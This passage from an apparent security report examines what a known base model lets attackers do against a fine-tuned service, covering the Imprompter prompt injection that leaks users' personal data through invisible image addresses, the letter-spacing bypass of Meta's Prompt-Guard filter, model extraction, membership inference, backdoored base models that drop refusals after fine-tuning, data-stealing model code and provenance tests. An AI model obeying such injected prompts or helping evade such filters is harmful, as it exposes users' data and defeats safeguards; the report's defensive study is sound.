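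Code Llama and Llemma are at the other end of the range. Meta trained Code Llama on hundreds of billions of additional tokens, mostly code, and other researchers then trained Llemma from Code Llama on mathematical text. Ordinary fingerprints almost never worked on either model, and sturdier fingerprints did little better. On most of the other models, the sturdier fingerprints recovered much of the effectiveness lost to fine-tuning.

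The models also differ in their data and methods, so the results don't show a simple relationship with the amount of training. Jailbreaks might survive more retraining than fingerprints, because any harmful reply counts as a success, while a fingerprint must produce one particular answer. But a provider may train its model to refuse jailbreaks and has no such reason to train against a fingerprint it doesn't know about.

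Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAFP* that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds to common kinds of text and has little effect on its responses to very unlikely strings. GCG jailbreaks are often unlikely strings too, so this could be a reason to expect more of them to survive fine-tuning.

Suppose that $\Delta$ is how much fine-tuning changes the logarithm of the probability of the fingerprint's answer. For one update to the weights, Tsai and colleagues derive the limit

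$$\Delta \leq \eta L^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right) + O(\eta^2),$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the largest possible size of the relevant gradients, $\rho$ is the share of training prompts that are also very unlikely strings, and $n$ is the number of examples in the update. The last term stands for effects that become negligible when $\eta$ is small. If unlikely strings are rare in the training data and each update uses many examples, the limit is small.

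But the limit covers only one update. Over 10,000 similar updates, the total change could be up to 10,000 times as large, so the formula doesn't rule out a large change over weeks of training. The derivation also assumes that ordinary examples push the fingerprint's answer up about as often as down, so their effects nearly cancel. That assumption may be reasonable for contract comments, but not if the provider trains the model to refuse strange-looking attack prompts.

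Tsai and colleagues found that their fingerprints survived nearly all the common changes they tested, including ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA. They explicitly assume that nobody retrains the model on a scale comparable to its original pretraining, so their results do not contradict the failures on Code Llama and Llemma.

The obvious experiment would be to train one base model for progressively longer on the same kind of data and test the same jailbreaks at each stage. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small version with attack images, and Tan and colleagues ran one with text, but both used far less training than a heavily retrained product receives. For now, the best guess is that exact attack strings become much less useful after extensive further pretraining, while reinforcement learning alone may not offer the same protection.

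### Two cases involving released products

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested attacks prepared on open-weight models against two commercial chat services, Mistral's Le Chat and the Chinese service ChatGLM. Both were *agents*, meaning the model could use tools such as a web browser or an image display.

The attack is a form of prompt injection. The user pastes in a prompt that looks like nonsense, perhaps after finding it on a website that promises better results. The prompt makes the model collect information from the conversation and put it into the web address of an image. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker. The image is invisible, so the user sees what looks like an empty reply.

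Fu and colleagues developed the prompts on Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and GLM-4-9B, both of which anyone can download. One set of prompts was designed to extract general keywords from conversations, and another to extract names, contact details and other personal information. The researchers then tried the best prompts on the matching services. Because the services limited them to about 35 conversations a day, they could test each prompt only once per conversation, on 98 conversations for keywords and 25 for personal information.

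In the table, the leak rate is the percentage of conversations in which the model produced a correctly formed web address for the leak. Precision is the percentage of extracted terms that came from the conversation or, in the last three rows, were personal information.

| Information and service | Leak rate, open model | Leak rate, service | Precision, open model | Precision, service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
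| Keywords, Le Chat | 90.0 | 84.7 | 87.2 | 70.1 |
| Keywords, ChatGLM | 89.6 | 99.0 | 77.1 | 62.5 |
| Personal, Le Chat | 100 | 100 | 79.8 | 70.4 |
| Personal, ChatGLM, first prompt | 92.0 | 96.0 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| Personal, ChatGLM, second prompt | 90.1 | 92.0 | 39.3 | 34.7 |

On Le Chat, the attack triggered a leak every time. Its precision was 70.4%, and the leaks contained about 41% of the personal information in the conversations, which is a serious breach of privacy. The abstract reports a success rate of "nearly 80%" on Le Chat, but that figure matches the precision on the downloaded model.

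Access to the weights helped the attack. When Fu and colleagues gave the services a plain-language version of the instruction to leak personal information, it worked in 44% of conversations on Le Chat and 40% on ChatGLM. A skilled attacker might have written a better plain-language prompt, but the nonsense prompts also hid their purpose from the user.

The ChatGLM results also show how an attack can fail when the attacker has only guessed which model a service uses. One prompt triggered a leak in 96% of conversations but never extracted personal information, because the service always sent back a term from the prompt itself. Fu and colleagues suspected that the service's model was much larger than the one they had downloaded and substantially different from it. They didn't know exactly which model was behind either service, but inferred that each was similar to its company's public release.

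This is good evidence that an attack developed on a downloaded model can also work on a commercial product. It is weaker evidence about services built on fine-tuned models, because Mistral and ChatGLM's developer were running models from their own families. It is unknown how much private training separated the public and commercial versions, and for Le Chat there may have been very little. The attack also didn't require the model to do anything that safety training would normally teach it to refuse, so it may have transferred more easily than a jailbreak would.

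Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it as medium severity and fixed it four days later by stopping Le Chat from displaying external images, and the researchers confirmed that this worked. They also tried several times to contact ChatGLM's team, which had only begun work on a fix by the time the paper came out in October. Willison (2024) argued in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* that all chat services should restrict images in this way.

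Mistral's fix didn't require changing the model. The same prompt might still have made the model write the web address, but the product no longer loaded the image. Transfer tests on a model alone can't measure this kind of protection, which can prevent a flaw in the model from harming a customer.

The other case is Prompt-Guard-86M, a small classifier that Meta released in July 2024 to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks before they reach a language model. Meta built it by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a public text-processing model from Microsoft. *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024), by the security company Robust Intelligence, describes how comparing the two models led to a simple way to bypass the filter.

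The company's researchers compared the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Fine-tuning had changed them very little, by less than 0.0003 on average. The embeddings of some words common in known attacks had changed much more, but those of single English letters had barely changed, so the researchers tried breaking attack text into separate letters. Prompt-Guard had detected all 450 of their test prompts, but after this change it detected only one. According to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, 433 of the prompts were injections and 17 were jailbreaks.

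The researchers used the comparison to decide where to look, but it didn't prove that the unchanged embeddings caused the failure. The model may instead have failed because text broken into letters was very different from Meta's training examples. Either explanation fits Tsai and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning has little effect on kinds of input that rarely appear in the training data.

The weights of both Prompt-Guard and its base model, mDeBERTa, were public, so this wasn't an attack on a private model through its known base. The researchers could measure exactly what fine-tuning had changed and test their idea directly on Prompt-Guard. If Meta had kept the fine-tuned weights private, the researchers could have studied mDeBERTa but not compared the two models. The weakness was a gap in the detection skill that fine-tuning added, not an inherited jailbreak, since mDeBERTa had never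 learned to detect attacks.

The case is still relevant to commercial services because a filter can have the same kind of problem as the model it protects. A provider that adds a filter built on a public model gives attackers a second model to study. Getting past the filter is not always enough for an attack to succeed, but it removes one layer of protection. SC Media reports that ChatGPT and Claude understood an injection written with spaces between its letters but refused to follow it. Meta was working on a fix when Robust Intelligence published its findings. Cisco, which later acquired Robust Intelligence, says that Meta fixed the problem.

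Researchers found both flaws and reported them to the companies concerned. Fu and colleagues warn that criminals could spread malicious prompts through online prompt collections, but they don't report anyone having done so. The two cases therefore don't show whether criminals or governments use known base models to prepare attacks, or how often.

Such attacks would also be hard to identify. A provider's logs might contain the attack prompt but wouldn't include which model the attacker had practised on. If the provider ran the prompt on the base model and it worked, that would be only weak evidence that the attacker had practised there, because a prompt found by trial and error on the service could also work on both.

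## What other attacks does a known base model make easier?

Transfer attacks use a public base model to make a private service misbehave. The same base model could help someone build a copy of the service, or find out which documents the provider used for fine-tuning. The base model itself can also be dangerous, because its publisher may have tampered with it.

### Copying the service

In *model extraction*, an attacker sends a service many inputs, records its outputs and trains another model to reproduce them. A competitor with a good copy of the contract assistant could sell a similar service without paying for the lawyers' comments used to train the original. The copy would also give an attacker white-box access to something close to the private model, which helps in preparing jailbreaks.

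An imitator who starts from the same Qwen checkpoint as the provider only has to teach the copy what fine-tuning changed, whereas one who starts from random weights has to teach it everything, including basic grammar. If the provider used LoRA, the changes consist of a small set of added matrices, so there is much less to learn.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied services built on BERT, a public language model from Google, by fine-tuning BERT on the services' answers. This worked better than the other setups they tried.

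Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, studied an extreme case, in which the provider leaves BERT unchanged and trains only a new final layer. Their targets were text classifiers, such as one that labels a sentence as positive or negative. BERT turns the sentence into a list of numbers $y$, and the private layer gives each label $i$ the score $a_i \cdot y + b_i$. The service converts the scores into probabilities and reports their logarithms. Subtracting one from the other gives

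$$\log p_2 - \log p_1 = (a_2 - a_1)\cdot y + (b_2 - b_1).$$

The attacker gets the left side of the equation from the service and computes $y$ on their own copy of BERT. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in which only the private weights are unknown. In the standard version of BERT, $y$ contains 768 numbers, so there are 769 unknowns, and 769 queries were enough to find them. The reconstructed model then agreed with the original on every test input.

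However, few providers would want to sell a classifier in which only the last layer had been changed. The researchers' version was right only 75% of the time, compared with 91% when they fine-tuned BERT as well. On a harder task with three labels, where guessing would have scored 33%, the figures were 43% and 83%. Using LoRA instead doesn't recreate the easy case for attackers, because its add-ons inside the model change the numbers that reach the last layer.

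When the researchers fine-tuned BERT too, the equations gave only approximate answers. Agreement fell to 83% on the two-label task, after 1,821 queries, and to 44% on the three-label task, after 3,456. Ordinary copying, which trains the public BERT on the service's answers, reached 75% agreement on the three-label task but used 39,270 queries. The attacks worked with sentences a customer might send, so a provider would have trouble spotting them from the content of the queries.

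*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that copy image classifiers adapted with LoRA, comparing attackers who started from the same base model as the original with attackers who didn't. The attacker knew the names of the categories, such as species of bird, and made pictures of them with an image generator. The attacker then queried the original only with pictures that the copy, still in training, was unsure about. The table gives the copy's accuracy after 10,000 queries, as a percentage of the original's, for StolenLoRA and for KnockoffNets, an older method that uses existing pictures.

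| Pictures | KnockoffNets, same base | KnockoffNets, different base | StolenLoRA, same base | StolenLoRA, different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 80.5 | 7.7 | 83.1 | 56.9 |
| Everyday objects | 90.7 | 43.8 | 94.5 | 68.8 |
| Indoor scenes | 92.6 | 48.9 | 96.6 | 76.1 |
| Food | 90.6 | 15.9 | 88.5 | 48.9 |
| Flowers | 77.3 | 14.4 | 88.7 | 62.0 |

When the attacker used the same base model as the target, even the older method usually came close to StolenLoRA, and it did better on the food test. The choice of base mattered more than the method. The StolenLoRA abstract misleadingly reports success of up to 96.6% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with a different base. That figure comes from the same-base test, and the best result with a different base was 76.1%.

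The comparison probably exaggerates the value of knowing the exact base. Wang and colleagues tested only one alternative, which was trained on fewer pictures and by a different method, so some of the gap may come from starting with a less suitable model. An attacker who didn't know the provider's base could still choose the best public model.

*Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides opposing evidence. The Gecko system hides customers' data from the provider. The customer runs a public image model on their own computer, encrypts the numbers it produces and sends them to the provider, whose private part of the model works on the encrypted numbers. Every customer therefore knows exactly which public model the service uses, so the researchers tested whether this made copying easier.

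The private service classified 95.48% of test pictures correctly. After 6,400 queries, an ordinary copy, made by retraining all of the same public model, reached 85.71%. A copy made by keeping the public model fixed and training only the rest reached 83.38%. A copy that reused everything Gecko exposes, including the step that compresses the public model's output, reached only 55.81%. Exposing these parts gave the attacker no advantage over ordinary copying.

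The base model could still help an imitator, since even the ordinary copy started from it. A separate test on simpler pictures gives better evidence of whether it does. Attackers who used a different public model did about as well as those who used the provider's base model, which conflicts with the StolenLoRA results. The most likely explanation is that an imitator needs a good starting model, and the provider's base is a safe choice but not always the only one.

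How a provider attaches its private part to the public model also affects how accurately an attacker can copy the service. When Wei and colleagues attached the private part only to the public model's final output, copies were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate than copies of Gecko, which draws on many of the public model's layers and so gives the attacker a more complicated relationship to learn. Exposing some of the service's private weights helped the attacker even more, raising the copy's accuracy by about 43 points at 5,000 queries.

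All the figures above are for copying classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. The contract assistant writes long replies, so each one gives an imitator more to learn from, but the imitator also has far more behaviour to copy. The results show that copying a narrow service can take only a few thousand queries, but they are little evidence of how much knowing the base model would help someone copy a chat assistant.

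### Learning about the fine-tuning data

A *membership inference* attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the record. A lawyer who confirmed that the contract assistant was trained on a confidential agreement might learn that one of the provider's clients had handled that deal.

The attack relies on the fact that training makes a model assign higher probability to the text it trained on. Probability alone is a poor test, because a model also finds standard legal wording easy to predict when it has never seen that document. A known base model offers a way to correct for this. The attacker can calculate

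$$d(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x),$$

which measures how much more likely the document $x$ became during fine-tuning.

For example, a standard lease might have a log probability of −300 on the base model and −290 on the fine-tuned one, while an unusual shipping contract goes from −420 to −340. The fine-tuned model still assigns the lease a higher probability, but the shipping contract's log probability rose by 80 and the lease's by only 10. This suggests that the shipping contract is more likely to have been in the fine-tuning data, but doesn't prove it, because learning from similar contracts could also produce an increase. The attacker can make this comparison only if the service reveals probabilities.

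Zingg and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that membership inference is only marginally stronger against models with open weights than against closed ones. It is generally weak against foundation models, the large general-purpose models that providers start from, and stronger against fine-tuned models. This is plausible because a fine-tuning set is much smaller than a foundation model's training set, and a provider may train on it several times, so each record can have a more detectable effect on the model.

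The comparison of open and closed models measures what an attacker gains from having the weights of the model under attack. The contract company publishes only the name of its base model, so an attacker still lacks the fine-tuned weights, which contain traces of the contracts. An attacker could compare the fine-tuned model with the base, but the review gives no figure for how much this would help. Fine-tuning itself probably puts the private data at greater risk than disclosing the base does.

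Keeping the fine-tuned weights private also preserves some protection, because the provider can limit queries, filter replies and watch for suspicious use. Zingg and colleagues point out that none of these measures work once people can run the model themselves. The measures are imperfect even for closed models, since researchers have extracted passages of training data from such models just by querying them.

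### Base models that change when a provider trains them

In the attacks described so far, an outsider studies a base model that was released in good faith. A dishonest publisher can do more, because they can tamper with the model before the provider downloads it.

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, built models that behaved normally when released but misbehaved after someone fine-tuned them on harmless data. During training, they repeatedly simulated a provider's fine-tuning and adjusted the original weights so that the unwanted behaviour would appear afterwards, while training the model to behave normally before fine-tuning. They also added random changes to the weights so that the effect would depend less on how a particular provider fine-tuned the model.

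In one test, the hidden behaviour was mentioning a fast-food brand. A tampered version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, mentioned the brand in 0.3% of replies before fine-tuning. The rate was 47.2% in a version fine-tuned on programming tasks, 65.3% in one fine-tuned on mathematics and 43.8% in one fine-tuned on medical questions. It was only 0.6% in a version fine-tuned on general instructions, probably because those examples taught the model to answer ordinary questions without mentioning the brand.

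Another test removed the model's refusals. Fine-tuning normally causes some loss of refusals, so the useful comparison is with an untampered model that received the same training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3.2 3B complied with.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| General instructions | 11.0 | 55.5 |
| Programming | 42.7 | 89.9 |
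| Mathematics | 24.2 | 94.7 |
| Medical questions | 22.5 | 92.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered model looked slightly safer than the ordinary one. A provider that relied on safety tests of the base model would have had no warning, and might have blamed its own data for the later failures.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the provider trained the model, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as remarkably robust. On Llama 3.2 1B, the advertising appeared in 12.7% to 43.6% of replies after full fine-tuning with the usual settings. It appeared in 0.2% to 8.8% of replies with LoRA, and in less than 5% with every other learning rate tested. The usual settings were similar to the defaults in popular training software, so many providers might use them. Longer training weakened the effect without removing it. Because the method needs a lot of computing, the largest model tested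 had 3 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the attack would work on the larger models behind many commercial services.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested several attacks under the same conditions. They found that attacks that edit a model's weights directly, which had worked on earlier models, were less effective on modern open ones.

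The simplest precaution is to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, the hidden behaviour emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a provider could find it early. But the tests have to cover more than the skill the provider was trying to improve, because a company that checked only whether its model had improved at mathematics could easily miss the advertising.

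### Malicious code supplied with a model

A published model may come with its own program code, which the provider runs to load and train it. This is common when a model has an unusual design. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require such code.

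Researchers have shown that malicious code can steal secrets from a provider's fine-tuning data even if the training computer has no internet connection. As the data passes through the model, the code looks for strings such as passwords, access keys and identity numbers and makes the model memorise them. After the provider launches its service, the attacker retrieves the secrets through ordinary queries. A built-in check lets the attacker distinguish real secrets from false ones the model generates.

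The researchers planted artificial secrets in three datasets, where the secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens, and used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B on the data. The attack recovered, character for character, 98.4% of the secrets from the programming data, 100% from the medical data and 99.1% from the emails. The model's performance on its intended task fell by less than 3%, so the provider would have had little reason to suspect an attack. LoRA gave no real protection here, although it greatly weakened the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues.

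A model can memorise only a limited amount. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, the recovery rate fell to 66.9% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 84.8% on an 8-billion-parameter one. But an attacker may need only one working access key to do serious damage.

Li, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

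The attack was hard to detect. Four code scanners raised no alerts, and none of 30 reviews by AI models identified the data theft. The researchers acknowledge that a person who carefully traced the flow of data through the code might find it. Providers can avoid the problem by refusing to run code supplied with a model, and can limit the damage by removing passwords and keys from the data first. Differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much a model can learn from any one example, reduced data recovery to zero. But it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning in some cases, and malicious code could switch it off.

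### Trust in the publisher

Both kinds of tampering succeed because the provider trusts whoever supplied the model, who may not be the original developer. Someone can alter a popular model and upload it under the same name to a website that looks genuine. Providers can detect a false copy by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, with the one the developer published. This check can't detect tampering by the developer.

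More openness helps only partly. Zingg and colleagues explain that outsiders can't practically confirm that a set of weights came from the published data and training code. Repeating the training would be very expensive and would almost certainly produce different weights. Published code is easier to inspect, and researchers have found malicious code in models on Hugging Face, but the failed reviews by scanners and AI models suggest that well-disguised code could still get through.

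Naming the base model doesn't create this risk, because a tampered model would behave the same way if the provider never named it. Naming might help a publisher who had hidden data-stealing code find the services worth querying, although the publisher could also try queries on likely services. If someone later discovers that a model is dangerous, customers who know which base model their service uses can check whether it is the same one and ask the provider for new tests. Otherwise, they have to rely on the provider to notice the discovery and tell them.

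The table sets out what each attack requires, including the jailbreaks discussed earlier.

| Attack | Public base weights | Knowledge of lineage | Queries to the service | Control of the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prepared on the base model | Required | Very useful for choosing the right base | Needed only to use the attack | Not needed |
| Copying the service | Useful | Useful, but by an uncertain amount | Usually thousands | Not needed |
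| Testing whether a record was in the fine-tuning data | Useful for comparison | Useful for comparison | Required | Not needed |
| Hidden behaviour that fine-tuning activates | Supplied by the attacker | Not needed | Not needed | Required, for the original or a false copy |
| Model code that steals fine-tuning data | Supplied with the malicious code | Useful for finding affected services | Required to retrieve the data | Required, for the original or a false copy |

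## Can a provider keep its base model secret?

Jailbreaks developed using a service's own base model usually work better against the service than those developed using an unrelated model, so a provider might try to protect itself by not naming its base model. This only helps if outsiders can't identify the model, and they may be able to do so through a mistake by the provider or by comparing the service's replies with those of public models.

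### How Cursor's base model came out

Anysphere makes the coding tool Cursor and publishes under the tool's name. On 19 March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, credited the model's improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run". That wording implies an earlier model, but the post didn't name one.

VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn identified the base within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed each request, and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again, but by then the name was public. The Decoder's *Cursor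 quietly built its new coding model* (2026) names the same base but attributes the discovery to Moonshot's own employees, so it is unclear who deserves the credit.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, confirmed that "Composer 2 started from an open-source base", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model*. He said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest. Co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss" and promised to name the base next time. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

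Later that month, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 and explained that the company had compared possible base models on how well they predicted its own code, their knowledge of programming, and how well they tracked changing information. In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* stated that the new model used the same Kimi checkpoint. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, 85% of that model's compute went into Cursor's additional training. If this share and the one for Composer 2 count compute in the same way, Cursor's additional training used about three times as much compute as the base model for Composer 2, and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5.

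Outsiders could learn from the identifier which model to download, but not how much Cursor had changed it to make Composer 2. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", but the technical report describes two stages of training before the reinforcement learning. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large collection made up mostly of code, then trained briefly on selected coding tasks. The reinforcement learning that followed updated all the weights. An attacker who relied on the identifier alone would have overestimated how similar the two models were.

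### Clues in the product

Clues about a coding model's origin had also emerged before Composer 2. In October 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released SWE-1.5 and said only that it was built on a strong open-source model. According to Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley*, a developer reportedly jailbroke SWE-1.5 and got a reply saying that it was built on GLM, a model family from the Beijing company Zhipu AI. Willison also guessed GLM. Zhipu then suggested that the base might be its GLM 4.6, according to TechSpot's *US "vibe coding" startups soar in value*, while Cognition made no comment.

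A model's reply about its origin is weak evidence, because its training data may include text written by other models and it can repeat their names as its own. Zhipu's statement is better evidence, though the company stood to benefit commercially from the attention and didn't sound certain.

Users found different clues in Cursor's first Composer model. It occasionally produced Chinese text, and one user noticed that it had the same tokenizer as DeepSeek's models. Providers nearly always keep the base model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because the weights only work with the tokens they were trained on. A customer who pays by the token can often see how many tokens a text contains and compare that with the counts from public tokenizers. But unrelated models can share a tokenizer, so a match only narrows the list of possible base models.

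Those clues never led to the kind of confirmation that followed Fynn's discovery. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* says that the company built the model on "the same pretrained model" as the first Composer, but again does not name it. A provider can therefore keep its base model officially secret for more than one product.

Employees and other companies can also reveal the base model. Some of the provider's own engineers have to know which model it is. Fireworks AI hosted both training and inference for Composer 2, so its staff could have known the base before the launch. Developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu know their own models better than anyone else does, which helps them examine a suspicious product. They also have good reason to announce that a successful product uses their model.

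### Testing a service against public models

A *provenance test* checks whether one model was derived from another, and it doesn't require a leak. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed one that uses only black-box access to the suspected descendant. They intended it for companies enforcing a licence or organisations finding which of their models came from a flawed base, but an attacker can run the same test.

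It relies on fine-tuning leaving many of a model's small habits alone. The tester writes a large number of short random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious continuation. Almost any model would finish a famous quotation in the same way, so agreement there reveals nothing. The tester sends each prompt $x_j$ to the service $g$ and to a possible base model $f$, and records the most likely next token from each. If the service picks tokens at random, the tester can repeat the prompt and take the most common answer. The similarity of the two models is the share of the $T$ prompts on which they agree:

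$$\mu = \frac{M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of prompts for which $f$ and $g$ give the same token.

No value of $\mu$ alone proves that the service was built on the suspected base, because unrelated models often agree too. The tester therefore calculates the same share for a set of *control models*, which have similar abilities to the suspected base but can't be ancestors of the service. The suspected base has to match the service significantly better than all of them do.

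Suppose that the contract assistant agrees with a Qwen checkpoint on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest of ten controls on 480. Across both comparisons the average rate of agreement is 55%, so the difference measured in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.48}{\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 \times \frac{2}{1000}}} \approx 6.3.$$

If the two models were equally similar to the assistant, a gap this large in Qwen's favour would occur less than once in a billion tests. With 500 matches instead of 620, $z$ would be 0.9, and chance would produce a gap that large about 19% of the time.

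Making ten comparisons instead of one increases the risk of a misleading result by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues apply a correction. They sort the ten probabilities from smallest to largest and require the smallest to be below 0.05/10, the next to be below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. In the example, the other nine controls match the assistant less often than the closest one, so all ten comparisons pass easily.

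If an outsider has no particular base in mind, they compare the service with all the candidates and controls at once, pick the most similar model, and check whether it is significantly more similar than each of the others. If the most similar model is a control, they end the test without naming a base.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this version on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with at most 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the parents the test named were correct (its precision), and it found the parents of 80 to 90% of the derived models (its recall). When the tester already suspected a particular base, precision was close to 100%.

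With more prompts, the test found more parent models but also made more mistakes. Statistical significance only rules out chance as the reason two models agree. Two medical models trained on similar textbooks may agree unusually often without either being derived from the other, and a test with enough prompts will detect that similarity too.

The choice of controls matters for the same reason. With four controls picked at random from the more varied of two collections, precision fell below 10%. A tester who compared a medical assistant only with general models could easily mistake its medical knowledge for evidence that it was built on a particular base model.

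### Tests that use fewer or better questions

Many random prompts are wasted because they don't help distinguish between the candidate base models. Nikolić and colleagues got the same accuracy with 500 prompts by choosing the ones on which the public models disagreed most. Later methods design questions around one base model, which an attacker can do whenever that model's weights are open.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the base model gets wrong in a distinctive way. The model must choose the same wrong answer whatever order the options come in and prefer it by a wide margin, and an unrelated model must seldom pick that answer. *Stemma* selects 40 such questions from 3,000 and asks the service each one four times, with the four options in a different order each time. This takes 160 queries, plus some beforehand to find a question format that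 the service answers properly.

One example compares Qwen2.5 7B with its own chat version and with the smaller Qwen3 1.7B. On 40 random questions, the chat version gave the base model's answer 32 times and Qwen3 did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the chat version matched 39 times and Qwen3 matched 10 times. The test can therefore separate different models within the same family, which an attacker needs because jailbreaks transfer poorly between generations. A match may not identify the exact checkpoint, such as whether the provider started from the raw version or the chat version, because Zhang and colleagues count a result as correct if the two models belong to the same line of descent.

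*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts GCG, the gradient method behind many of the jailbreaks described earlier, to write prompts that make the base model slightly prefer one arbitrary word to another. The preference is deliberately weak because any model might share a strong one, while a weak one depends on the details of a particular set of weights. The prompts also make all other words unlikely, so ordinary fine-tuning is less likely to disturb the comparison. A service that shares enough of 300 such preferences is probably built on that base model. If the service reports token probabilities, the test takes 300 queries. If it returns only text, the tester has to repeat each prompt about 100 times to see which word comes up more often.

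The most reliable evidence of a model's origin comes from its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes how to test whether two models started from separate random weights. The test compares how similar the two models are with how similar artificial copies are, where the copies would have been equally likely if the models were unrelated. It gives exact probabilities whatever data the developers trained on, and it continued to work after long fine-tuning. A second version still works if someone has rearranged the weights to disguise their origin. But the tester needs both sets of weights, so an outsider can't use the test on a closed service. It could be used if the weights leaked, or if a court or regulator could demand them.

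| Method | Access to the suspected descendant | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Next tokens | 3,000, or 500 selected ones | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written answers | About 160 | Found 87.8% of related pairs, with 1% false alarms |
| Hu and colleagues, text only | Next tokens | About 30,000 | Found 87–96% of further-trained models, with at most 1.5% false alarms |
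| Hu and colleagues, with probabilities | Token probabilities | 300 | Found 90–97% of further-trained models, with under 1% false alarms |
| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | All the weights | None | Found every related pair among 21 models |

These results come from different collections of models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Zhang and colleagues made a direct comparison on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and the older methods did far worse than their inventors had reported. The comparison used AUC, the probability that a related pair gets a higher score than an unrelated one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Stemma scored 0.967, Nikolić and colleagues' method 0.556, and Hu and colleagues' method 0.516. Hu and colleagues had measured at least 0.94 for their own method in every text-only test.

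Much of the gap probably comes from the chat template, the formatting that a chat product adds around each message. In half of the comparisons, the researchers gave the base model bare text but questioned many of the suspected descendants through a template. When they used bare text for every model, the score for Nikolić and colleagues' method rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's. But the method scored only 0.722 when the base model also had a chat template, so a mismatch in format can't explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues were also testing rivals to their own method, and may not have set them up to perform as well as they could.

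Customers of a commercial service can't remove its template or hidden instructions, so the older methods are probably less accurate on closed products than their published results suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 1,260 pairs while varying the hidden instructions, adding retrieved documents or changing how the model picked its words. It still found 93.5% of the related pairs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

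### Where the tests stop working

Heavy retraining is the main obstacle to identifying a base model. Nikolić and colleagues expect their test to miss models that have changed a great deal. Hu and colleagues found that the models their test missed had usually lost much of their general ability. The missed descendants of one Mistral model scored around 20% lower than the base on standard benchmarks. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of damage to the descendants rather than a fragile test, but a provider who needs a model only for contracts or code might accept such a loss. None of these studies reports testing a product like Composer 2, whose further training used several times the base model's own compute.

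The evidence also does not cover models as large as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. The largest models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison had 14 billion. Hu and colleagues found similarly strong results in models with up to 20 billion, but Kimi K2.5 is about fifty times larger than that. There is no obvious reason why a larger model would lose the behavior inherited from its base model more easily, but nobody has shown that it keeps it.

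Hu and colleagues ran their prompts through two prompt-injection detectors. One let 95% of the prompts through and the other let 81% through, and the prompts that got through still identified at least 92% of the further-trained descendants of Llama 3 8B. A stricter filter on subject matter might do better. If the contract assistant refused every question unrelated to contracts, neither random prompts nor general-knowledge questions would get a usable answer. The tester would then need new questions about contracts, on which unrelated legal models are more likely to give the same answers.

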